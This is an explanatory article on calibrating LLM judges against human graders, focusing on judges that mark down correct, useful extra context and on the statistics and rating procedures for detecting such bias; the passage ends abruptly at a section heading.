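# Calibrating LLM judges against human scores, and the penalty on useful extra context

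## What an LLM judge does and what calibrating it means

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores another language model's answers against written criteria. Companies and researchers use judges to compare models, test new versions before release and monitor the quality of products in use. They do so mainly because a judge can grade a large test set cheaply, whereas people grade slowly and must be paid again for each new model or prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the method, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes LLM judging as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

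An LLM judge's score stands in for the score a person would have given, so its value depends on how closely the two match. Calibration means measuring that match and reducing any mismatch. For example, a judge may deduct points for correct and helpful material that the question did not strictly ask for, while people may value it.

### Grading one answer at a time

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer on its own. The developer assembles a prompt containing the question, the answer and a rubric, which sets out the criteria and describes the scores. A rubric can be holistic, with one overall score, or analytic, with a separate verdict on each criterion. A criterion may call for a yes or no ("states the correct dose") or for a choice among ordered levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of each level. Rao and Callison-Burch's software, also called Autorubric, sends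 the judge each criterion in a separate call, so that a verdict on style is less likely to influence the verdict on accuracy.

The developer may add a reference answer for the judge to compare with the answer it is grading. This helps most when the judge might not work out the right answer on its own. Zheng and colleagues found that, on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

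The judge then returns a reason and a score. Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason for every verdict so that a person can audit the grading, though they caution that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact. With an analytic rubric, the software combines the verdicts on each criterion into one score. If every criterion is a yes-or-no test with a positive weight, the score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The developer then averages the scores over the whole test set and publishes the average as the model's result. If the judge only passes or fails each answer, the average is the share of answers that pass.

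In pairwise comparison, the main alternative, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge can pick up small differences this way that single-answer grading misses. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and a win does not show that either answer is good enough.

### Essential content, useful extra context and padding

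Suppose a user asks what internal temperature chicken should reach, and the model answers, "74 °C (165 °F), measured in the thickest part with the probe off the bone." Human graders give the answer 5 out of 5. The LLM judge gives it 3, with "unrequested information" as its stated reason.

The temperature is the essential content, meaning what an answer must contain to count as good, whatever else it includes. It is also correct, since the US government's food-safety chart, *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature*, lists 165 °F (74 °C) for all chicken, turkey and other poultry.

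The advice on where to put the probe is useful extra context, meaning it is correct, relevant and helpful to the reader but not essential. *Do You Know the Correct Place to Insert Your Food Thermometer?* (US Department of Agriculture, 2023) explains that if the thermometer is in the wrong place, parts of the food may still be undercooked when the reading looks safe. In a study by the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service, people prepared raw breakfast sausage in a test kitchen. Half of them used a thermometer, and 92% of those put it in the wrong spot. A cook who knows only the safe temperature can follow it and still serve unsafe food, which is a good reason for the human graders to give the answer full marks.

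Padding is repetition, filler or off-topic text that adds length but no value. The chicken answer has none, but it would if it repeated the temperature in other words or went on to the history of poultry farming. For one of their tests, Zheng and colleagues added padding to answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, then put the rephrased copy in front of the original.

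Length alone cannot distinguish padding from useful extra context, because both make an answer longer. The distinction also depends on the reader. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM-RUBRIC* that reasonable human graders differ over whether they prefer concise or detailed text. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), human graders mostly marked answers down for defects in redundant content, while LLM judges concentrated on overlap with the answer key and often missed errors outside it. The judges were more lenient than the humans in that case, so a rule telling them to ignore everything beyond the essential content would have made them worse.

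The chicken error occurs in practice. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how language models handle memories of their users, a linguist classified the cases in which a judge's verdict differed from the human one. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 16 of 96 such cases were correct answers that the judge had rejected as over-informative. With a second judge, POLLUX, 2 of 77 were, and in 8 other cases POLLUX accepted answers that people had found over-informative. DeepSeek-R1 differed from the human verdict on about 6% of the questions, so it made this particular error on roughly 1% of them. The rate evidently depends on the judge, and it might be very different on a benchmark with longer or more explanatory answers.

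### Three things called calibration

People who work with LLM judges use "calibration" for at least three procedures. All three need human labels (the scores or verdicts that people gave to the same answers) but use them differently.

**Checking agreement.** The developer has people and the judge grade the same answers, then compares their scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "calibrate" in this sense when it advises developers to calibrate LLM graders closely with human experts, so they can be confident that the two diverge little. The check doesn't change any scores, but it may lead the developer to rewrite the rubric or reject the judge. In the chicken example, the signed error (the judge's score minus the human score) is −2. If the pass mark is 4, this is also a false rejection, because the judge fails an answer that people accept.

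A developer who checks only whether a judge ranks outputs in the same order as a human can miss differences in their scores. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) imagine a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two rankings match perfectly, but the worker rates three summaries as usable and the judge rates none as usable.

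**Mapping scores onto the human scale.** The developer leaves the judge unchanged and converts its scores afterwards, using a calibration set of answers scored by both people and the judge. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, study a version that matches positions in the two score distributions. Suppose the judge scored 40% of the calibration answers 3 or lower, and people scored 40% of them 4 or lower. A judge's 3 then corresponds to a human 4, so the software converts every later 3 into a 4. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, fit a more elaborate conversion on 200 labelled examples, because a judge may be systematically stricter or more lenient than human raters. They then test it on a held-out set of human-labelled answers not used in the fitting.

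This kind of conversion corrects the scale of the scores but does not change the order of the answers. Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets with four judge models, and 14 of the methods significantly improved on the raw scores. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after conversion. This limit matters for extra context because a conversion that uses only the final score cannot distinguish the chicken answer's 3 from the 3 of an answer that really was mediocre, so it raises both. Hashemi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training a small neural network to predict individual human graders' scores from the judge's responses to nine rubric questions, including one on conciseness. Two answers with the same overall score can then receive different corrections if the judge's other responses differ.

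**Correcting an average.** The third procedure leaves the individual verdicts as they are and adjusts only the reported result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe it for pass-or-fail grading. From a calibration set the developer estimates the judge's sensitivity, the share of answers people accept that the judge also accepts, and its specificity, the share of answers people reject that the judge also rejects. If people would accept a share θ of all the answers, the share that the judge passes will on average be

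sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts good answers that the judge passes, and the second counts bad answers that it passes. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and people would accept 90% of a model's answers, the judge will pass about 0.81 + 0.03, or 84%, of them. Someone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation to recover the 90%. This corrects the overall rate but not the individual verdicts, so if the judge failed the chicken answer, that verdict will still mislead a developer who reads it to find out what to fix.

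Success in one of these procedures does not guarantee success in the next. Lyu and Thompson rescaled the scores of a large group of judges until the average error was almost zero, but the typical judge's acceptance rate, the share of responses scored above the pass mark, still differed from the workers' rate by 10.7 percentage points. Only a conversion fitted to the acceptance rate itself closed that gap. The discussion below covers all three senses of calibration. It leaves out other uses of the word, such as the calibration of a judge's confidence, the subject of *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), and "few-shot calibration", Rao and Callison-Burch's name for putting worked examples in the judge's prompt.

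### Why a larger test does not remove the error

Some of a judge's errors are random. The judge scores one answer a point too high and the next a point too low, and over many questions these errors roughly cancel. The chicken error doesn't cancel, because it pushes scores in one direction. Suppose, in the same invented case, that 40% of a model's answers include useful extra context and the judge takes two points off each of them. The model's average falls by 0.8 points, whether the test has a hundred questions or a hundred thousand.

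Current judges do make systematic errors. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations, built on six families of models, with ratings from workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. Of the 33, 29 gave lower scores on average than the workers, and the median gap was 1.18 points on the nine-point scale. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share rated acceptable by each judge ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Only one worker rated each response, so any single disagreement may be the worker's mistake, but random mistakes would not consistently push the average in one direction. The study does not trace the judges' strictness to extra context in particular.

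A judge can agree with people on most answers and still be one-sided in the same way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Nearly all the disagreements were false rejections. The judge rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted answers that people rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, the judge accepted 62.1% of the answers, while people accepted 72.0%. The benchmark's example of this strictness is an answer with too little detail, so at least some of the strictness had a cause other than extra context.

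Adding more questions of the same kind would not narrow that gap of about ten points. Lee and colleagues show that a larger test set reduces the uncertainty from sampling only some of the possible questions but has no effect on the judge's bias. The reported margin of error shrinks, but the result is still too low.

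## Collecting human scores that can serve as the standard

Calculating signed error or false rejection means treating the human label as correct. If the raters were careless or graded only one kind of answer, the developer may blame the judge for the raters' mistakes or overlook mistakes the judge made.

### Choosing the answers

A calibration set should consist of real answers and cover every response type the judge will grade. A plain random sample often fails to do this. If 80% of a product's questions ask for a short fact, 200 randomly chosen answers will include only about 40 instructions, explanations and refusals combined. It is better to group the answers by response type and length, draw a fixed number from each group, and record how common each group is in real use so the groups can be weighted correctly in an overall average. The number needed per group depends on the precision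 the developer wants.

A sample of short answers cannot reveal a judge's penalty on useful extra context. Suppose a judge takes two points off any answer with such context, and the developer tests it on 200 answers such as "74 °C (165 °F)". None of them has extra context, so the judge agrees with the raters on every answer and the signed error is zero. Testing 20,000 answers of the same kind would give the same result. If the developer then uses the judge on a model that writes explanations, that model's average score will be too low.

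For each response type, the scored set should include some answers with useful extra context, some with padding and some with neither. Choosing long answers does not ensure this mix, because length can come from essential content or padding. If people and the judge both mark down the padded answers, their agreement there can hide a disagreement about the useful ones. Raters should tag which answers are which after scoring, since looking for unnecessary content first may make them score more harshly.

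The set also needs enough bad answers. Specificity depends only on the answers that people reject, so if people accept 90% of a sample of 100, the estimate is based on ten answers and a single verdict moves it by ten percentage points. A judge that passed everything would still agree with people on 90% of that sample. Weaker models and user complaints are good sources of bad answers. A weak model's failures may be unusually easy to spot, though, so some bad answers should come from the model under test. Picking extra answers because the judge failed them over-represents the judge's rejections, which distorts both sensitivity and specificity unless the developer corrects for it.

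Before anyone revises the rubric, the developer sets aside some of the answers as a held-out set, with the same mix of types and lengths as the rest. All answers to the same question should go in the same set. Otherwise, a rubric fitted to the quirks of one question will look better on the held-out answers than it really is.

### Criteria that change during grading

Raters need criteria to grade outputs, but they often discover those criteria while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. The practitioners graded outputs from a prompt that extracted the names of entities in tweets.

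Two of the practitioners first required every entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this of most entities instead. Some added criteria when they found unexpected kinds of mistakes, and several changed earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with previous grades, without believing that the output was bad. The study was small and covered a single task, and longer sessions might have produced steadier criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more of their students' work, and then regrade.

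The same thing could easily happen with extra context. A rater may dismiss the first note about where to put a thermometer probe as irrelevant, then realise twenty answers later that cooks need it. If the early labels aren't revised, the calibration set contains two standards, and no judge can match both. Drift can also make a model look better than it is, since relaxing the proper-noun rule would raise the grades without any change in the outputs. If raters finish one model's answers before starting another's, a change in their criteria will look like a difference between the models.

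This suggests the following order of work:

1. Raters read a batch of answers before anyone fixes the rubric. One practitioner in the study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more first.
2. They grade a pilot batch and write down their reasons, and the developer revises the rubric where those reasons show that a criterion is missing or ambiguous.
3. The developer freezes the rubric, and the raters regrade the pilot batch from the beginning.
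4. They grade the rest of the calibration set, with answers from different models shuffled together.
5. They grade the held-out set last, under the same rubric.

If the developer later rewords the rubric only to make it clearer to the judge, the human labels are still valid. If the change alters what counts as a good answer, people have to grade the answers again.

### Same rubric, separate scores

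Human raters and the LLM judge should work from the same rubric, or a gap between their scores may only reflect different instructions. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) copied the forms that human raters had used into the judges' prompts and added no special instructions for the models.

However, when human raters and the LLM judge share a rubric, comparing their scores can miss faults in the rubric itself. If the rubric deducts points for unrequested information, a conscientious rater will give the chicken answer a 3 too, and the comparison will show perfect agreement even though the rubric is penalising useful content. To catch this, raters can give an overall verdict on whether the answer would serve the person who asked before applying the criteria. EvalGen makes a similar comparison. The user gives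 each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool reports how often the automatic checks fail outputs that the user liked. A check that penalised useful extra context would have a high rate of such failures.

Raters should not see the judge's scores. The best evidence for this comes from *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4o with trained human raters. They judged answers from 45 entries to the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), part of a series of shared evaluations of search and question-answering systems. The systems looked up documents, wrote answers from them and cited their sources. For each sentence, the rater and GPT-4o decided whether the first cited passage supported it fully, partially or not at all.

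On 22 topics, raters graded without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels matched its labels for 56% of 6,742 sentences. On another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label while grading, and agreement rose to 72% of 4,165 sentences. Some of the increase may be due to the different topics, but Thakur and colleagues observe that raters who saw GPT-4o's label were more likely to agree with it unless it was obviously wrong. Labels collected this way may contain fewer careless mistakes, but they exaggerate how well the judge agrees with people.

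Several raters should score each answer independently. With only one rater, nobody can tell whether a particular disagreement with the judge is the judge's error or the rater's.

### How often the human label is wrong

Thakur and colleagues then tested who was right when people and GPT-4o disagreed. They drew 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and an independent assessor relabelled them. When the original raters had not seen GPT-4o's labels, the assessor's label matched GPT-4o's in 51% of cases, the original rater's in 31%, and neither in 18%. When the raters had seen GPT-4o's labels, the assessor's label matched GPT-4o's in 52% of cases and the rater's in 37%.

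These figures do not show that GPT-4o is more accurate than people in general. The assessor looked only at disagreements, so any mistakes the rater and GPT-4o shared went unexamined. There was also only one assessor, who agreed with GPT-4o only modestly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, the result gives serious reason to doubt the human labels. If the assessor was right, the original rater was wrong in 69% of the disagreements from the first group of topics. Since disagreements made up 44% of that group, roughly 30% of its human labels would be wrong.

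Most of the human mistakes that Thakur and colleagues describe came from careless reading. Raters overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and answered "no support". They occasionally found full support where the passage offered none, perhaps because they relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing.

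Mistakes like these can create a signed error that the judge did not cause. With the study's weights of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, the raters who worked from scratch gave an average of 0.53 and GPT-4o gave 0.64, a gap of 0.11 that makes the judge look too lenient. But in the disputed cases across both groups of topics, the original raters chose "no support" 47% of the time, while the independent assessor chose "full support" 50% of the time. At least part of the gap therefore probably came from raters who missed support that was there. Adjusting GPT-4o to match them would train it to repeat their oversights.

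Sometimes an entire human evaluation is unreliable. Huidrom and Belz examined three published evaluations that two other teams had each rerun under closely matched conditions. In every case, one rerun agreed with the original and the other contradicted it. For the informativeness of meeting summaries, the original average scores correlated at 0.99 with one rerun and 0.01 with the other. For how well basketball reports avoided unnecessary repetition, the correlations were 0.87 and −0.62. The rerun that disagreed ranked a template-based system first, although the original raters had ranked it last.

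Each of these correlations covers only five or seven sets of texts. Huidrom and Belz chose the cases because the repetitions conflicted, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. The researchers suspect an unusual sample of raters in some cases and processing errors in others, such as a reversed sign or scores that had lost their link to the texts. They also ran twelve groups of LLM judges, and the results from all twelve largely supported the original evaluation and the repetition that agreed with it. This is useful evidence, but the twelve results are not independent because the groups shared models, and different LLMs can also make the same mistakes. In the TREC disagreements, a second LLM agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the human assessor did.

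A developer can catch some processing errors by adding a few answers known to be bad, such as obvious nonsense, and checking that they have the lowest average scores.

### Length bias in human labels

Using more raters reduces the effect of individual mistakes but does not remove a bias that the raters share. The most important example here is a preference for length. If raters like long answers for their length, a judge that scores those answers lower may seem to penalise useful context when it is actually marking down padding.

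People tend to slightly prefer the longer of two answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which an LLM applying a preference for longer answers matched 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. Guessing would match about half.

Some of these choices are mistakes. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for them in a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two answers. They built a test set in which the better answer was concise, then estimated which human labels made a model trained on the data do worse on that test. When annotators re-examined 100 labels flagged this way, they judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The researchers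 were among the annotators, but they did not see the original labels while they worked. The 13% is the better guide to the whole dataset because the 47 came from labels already flagged as likely errors.

A preference for longer answers is not always a bias, however. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that thorough explanations with supporting evidence tend to be longer, and that people often rate them higher for good reason. A calibration set with tagged answers can test whether raters also reward padding. If they score useful extra context high and padding low, they prefer the content. If they score both high, their labels are a poor standard for judging a penalty on context. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that a gap between people and a judge may come from human bias, and that correcting the judge brings it closer to human preferences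 rather than to an absolute standard.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) audited JudgeLM-100K, a dataset for training judges, and presented some of its labels as evidence of human bias. These examples need more care than they have received. One question asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea. The answer "no" scores 2, while an answer that lists nine unrelated questions before replying scores 4. For another question, a suitable article title and a title followed by a jumble of unrelated text both score 10.

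But those scores came from GPT-4, not people. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used it to generate the judgements in the *JudgeLM* training data, and checked and re-annotated only the separate validation set themselves. The examples therefore show an LLM judge rewarding long, incoherent answers, and are weak evidence about human raters. They are also a few selected cases, one of which favours the shorter answer. Anyone who reuses an existing dataset as a human standard should first check who or what produced its labels.

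### One agreed label or several acceptable ones

When raters disagree about an answer, the developer can settle on one label or record the labels people consider acceptable. The better choice depends on why the raters disagree.

Adjudication works well when raters disagree because one of them made a mistake. The raters compare their reasons, and if they still disagree, another person decides according to the rubric, again without seeing the judge's score. A rater who overlooked a sentence will usually change the label once someone points to it. Adjudication gives each answer a single verdict, which makes sensitivity and specificity easy to calculate. The developer should still keep the original labels, because they show how much the raters agreed before discussion. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports this agreement where it is available and treats human preference labels as a "noisy target"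 rather than as the truth.

Other disagreements remain even when everyone reads carefully. In the EvalGen study, two practitioners had the same criterion against entities with hashtags but interpreted it in different, reasonable ways. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the tool to leave out Nike, and the other wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Disagreement also grows when answers are close in quality. Feng and colleagues had graduate students compare pairs of answers, showing each pair to different students in opposite orders. The students' verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of the pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when they all came from one capable model.

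In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases in which a single rater can see more than one rating as correct. They recommend asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable (a response set) instead of making them choose one.

Suppose ten people grade an answer with some extra context. Four think it should clearly pass, three think it should clearly fail, and three think either verdict is reasonable. If those three have to choose, four people in total pass the answer when the three lean towards strictness and seven do when they lean towards leniency, even though their opinion of the answer is the same. With response sets, graders mark every verdict they find acceptable, so seven accept a pass and six accept a fail. A judge that fails this answer has not made a clear mistake, even if a majority vote passed it.

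The forced choices alone do not provide this information. Four passes out of ten might come from the group just described, or from a group in which six people would never accept the answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices determine the response sets only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem right.

Whether human scores are collected as forced choices or response sets can change which judge a developer selects. In the worst case across 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, the judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of the experiments with eight LLMs, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxic comments by response sets but came seventh by forced choices. These results depend partly on simulation because the existing datasets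 contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a range of possible human response sets.

The simplest remedy is to make the rubric unambiguous. For extra context, the developer can state whether correct, relevant material that the user did not request should affect the score. Where a clear rule is impossible, a pass-or-fail form can include a third option for answers that could reasonably go either way, and a five-point form can ask raters to mark every score they would defend. Collecting these response sets takes raters more effort, but a developer who already has many forced choices does not need to start again. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 answers, and using them to estimate how raters resolve their doubts, worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every answer.

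## How to measure whether the judge agrees with people

Once people and the judge have scored the same answers, the developer can compare the two sets of scores. Researchers use several statistics for this, and each one leaves something out. Most can easily miss a penalty on useful extra context, because the penalty affects only some answers and barely changes their order.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

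When people and the judge each pass or fail every answer, four percentages show how often they agree and how they disagree. In the legal benchmark *Beyond Case Law*, both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected.

**Percent agreement** is the share of answers that get the same verdict from the judge and from people, here 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. It is easy to understand, but a judge that passed everything would still score 72%.

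**Cohen's kappa** allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. C is the agreement expected if people and the judge kept their pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. Here people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%, so C is 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379, or about 0.55, and kappa is about 0.74. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that passes everything. It also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If people had accepted 95% of the answers, and the judge's error rates on good and bad answers had stayed the same, kappa would have been about 0.35.

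**Sensitivity** and **specificity** separate the two kinds of error:

sensitivity = answers both accept / answers people accept = 61.2 / 72.0 = 85%

specificity = answers both reject / answers people reject = 27.1 / 28.0 = 97%

This judge rejects about one good answer in seven and accepts about one bad answer in thirty. Kappa does not show that difference. It would be exactly the same if the judge had instead wrongly accepted 10.8% of all answers and wrongly rejected 0.9%.

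Medical benchmarks often report **macro F1**. For the "pass" verdict, precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the same thing as sensitivity. They combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The developer calculates F1 for "fail" in the same way and averages the two scores to get macro F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 because it gives both verdicts equal weight, so a judge gains less by favouring the more common one. Like kappa, macro F1 stays the same if the numbers of false rejections and false acceptances are swapped, so a developer who suspects that a judge is too strict also needs sensitivity and specificity.

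### Scores on a scale

For scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, let H be the human score for an answer (usually the average or median of several raters' scores), J the judge's score, and N the number of answers.

mean absolute error = sum of |J − H| / N

signed error = sum of (J − H) / N

Mean absolute error gives the typical size of a disagreement but not its direction. Mean signed error shows whether the judge scores higher or lower than people on average, but it can be 0 for a judge that is often wrong, because opposite errors cancel. Reporting both helps, because if the two values are the same size, every error goes in the same direction.

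Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores. Pearson correlation is

r = covariance of J and H / (standard deviation of J × standard deviation of H).

Spearman's rank correlation applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the scores. It equals 1 when the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do. Pearson's equals 1 only if the gaps between the judge's scores are also proportional to the gaps between the human scores. Both show whether a judge can tell better answers from worse ones, but not how strictly it scores, as Lyu and Thompson's paralegal example showed.

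### A penalty hidden in good statistics

Suppose a calibration set has 100 answers. Sixty are terse answers to requests for a short fact, and the judge gives each the same score as people do. The other forty are explanations with useful extra context, and the judge scores each one point lower than people do. In both groups, people's scores are spread evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5. The pass mark is 4.

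| Measure | All 100 answers | 60 terse answers | 40 with useful extra context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed error | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The correlation is high because the human scores vary much more than the penalty does. The human scores have a variance of 1.25, and the penalty adds 0.24 to the variance of the judge's scores, so r is the square root of 1.25 / 1.49, or about 0.92. A developer who saw only this figure would probably approve the judge.

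The overall signed error of −0.4 shows that the judge is strict, but it could be misread as mild strictness on every answer. If a judge took a point off 40 randomly chosen answers with the same spread of human scores, every number in the first column would be the same. Only a split by response type shows that the signed error is 0 for terse answers and −1 for explanations. Even after the split, the correlations would not reveal the problem, because the judge takes the same amount off every explanation and leaves their order unchanged.

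Agreement looks even better when the same scores are converted to pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge and the people agree on 90% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.80. Thirty of the forty penalties no longer show up because the lower score is still on the same side of the pass mark. The other ten apply to explanations that people scored 4 and the judge failed.

If one response type includes some answers with useful extra context and some without, the developer should also split the results by the tags that raters added after scoring. Small groups give imprecise results, though. The 50% sensitivity in the table is based on 20 answers that people accepted. In a real sample of that size, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points.

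### Which way judges err

In studies that report the direction of disagreement, LLM judges are often but not always stricter than people. In *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges, a Gemma model and a Qwen model, decided whether a model's advice followed a documented social custom, such as that a host in Indonesia should set a gift aside to open later. Three people gave 105 labels to 65 of the answers, as some answers got more than one.

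The Gemma judge agreed with 85.7% of the human labels (kappa 0.72) and the Qwen judge with 86.7% (kappa 0.73). The judge was stricter than the person in 86.7% of Gemma's disagreements and 85.7% of Qwen's. The published percentages imply that Gemma rejected 13 answers that people accepted and accepted only 2 that people rejected, which gives a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of about 95%. The sample is small, and Arif and colleagues do not link the strictness to extra context.

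*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' answers respect human rights, found that three of its judges, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to wrong flags was about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another, although worked examples reduced it to about 5 to 1. ChatGPT wrongly flagged acceptable answers more often than it missed violations. These ratios depend partly on how many violations are in the sample, so sensitivity and specificity are better measures of strictness.

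The same judges can also be too strict with some answers and too lenient with others. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, individual judges had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with human annotators, close to the agreement between the annotators themselves. Yet they rejected 25–29% of answers that people had marked as different but valid, compared with about 5% of answers marked as correct. Both judges also accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. A different solution to a riddle is not the same as extra context, but these results show that a judge can agree strongly with people overall and still reject one kind of good answer too often.

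### Why agreement between people is the comparison

A kappa of 0.5 between a judge and people may mean that the judge is poor or that the task is hard. If two people give an answer different labels, no judge can match both. The useful baseline is therefore how well people agree with one another, measured with the same statistic on the same answers.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two human evaluators rated how far each of 100 responses endorsed a limitation, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same score as one evaluator 80% of the time and as the other 62% of the time. Both rates are higher than the 56% at which the two evaluators matched each other. On GPT-4o's responses, the evaluators matched only 18% of the time. There were only 11 of those responses, but the drop suggests why a developer should not use a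 human agreement rate measured on a different set of answers.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses the same kind of comparison. Its validation set has 29,511 judgements about whether an answer meets a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes the method as comparing the judge with each physician, and each physician with the others who labelled the same item. Gemma-4-31B had a macro F1 of 0.698 and OpenAI's own judge, GPT-4.1, had 0.709, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

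*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that the 0.709 score mostly reflects disagreement among physicians, who differed on about 22.5% of cases, rather than a weakness of GPT-4.1. Agreement between physicians also varied by theme, from a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73. Whether the judge scores higher than physicians can depend on the choice of cases. On 52 HealthBench cases also used in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, English-language judges had an F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 for physicians.

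Two judges can agree with physicians about equally well and still give different scores. When the *MeditronFO* team used its own judge to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported on one part of HealthBench. On two other sets, it scored higher than OpenAI's best reported result, even though the team had run it with less reasoning effort. No single correction could remove differences in both directions, so the team advises against comparing its scores with published ones.

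#### Averaged labels make judges look better

A human baseline can still be unfair if researchers compare the judge with the average of several raters but compare the raters only in pairs. Suppose half the variance in each of five raters' scores comes from real quality and half from independent personal error. Any two raters will correlate at 0.50. A judge with errors of the same size will correlate at about 0.65 with the average of the five, because averaging cancels some of the raters' errors, so the judge will look better than a person even though it isn't. Comparing each rater with the average of the other four gives 0.63, which is a much fairer baseline.

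*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to three benchmarks, which cover code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. Overall, the best judge from each original study agreed with the human panel less than a left-out human did.

He and colleagues also identified a problem with looking only at the answers people dispute. Raters by definition agree little on these answers, so almost any outsider compares well with them. When they took one human rater out of the group and put that person in the judge's place, the person also appeared to beat the other raters on disputed code summaries.

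It is better to test the judge on answers where people agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a Llama judge sorted what happened to the model's original claim into four categories. Its kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. The paper suggests that the categories were hard for everyone, but on responses where the two experts agreed, the judge chose their category only 44.9% of the time. The judge evidently made many mistakes on cases that people found clear, which could not be seen from the similar kappas. With only two categories, whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the figure rose to 85.2%.

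#### Results from one task do not carry over to another

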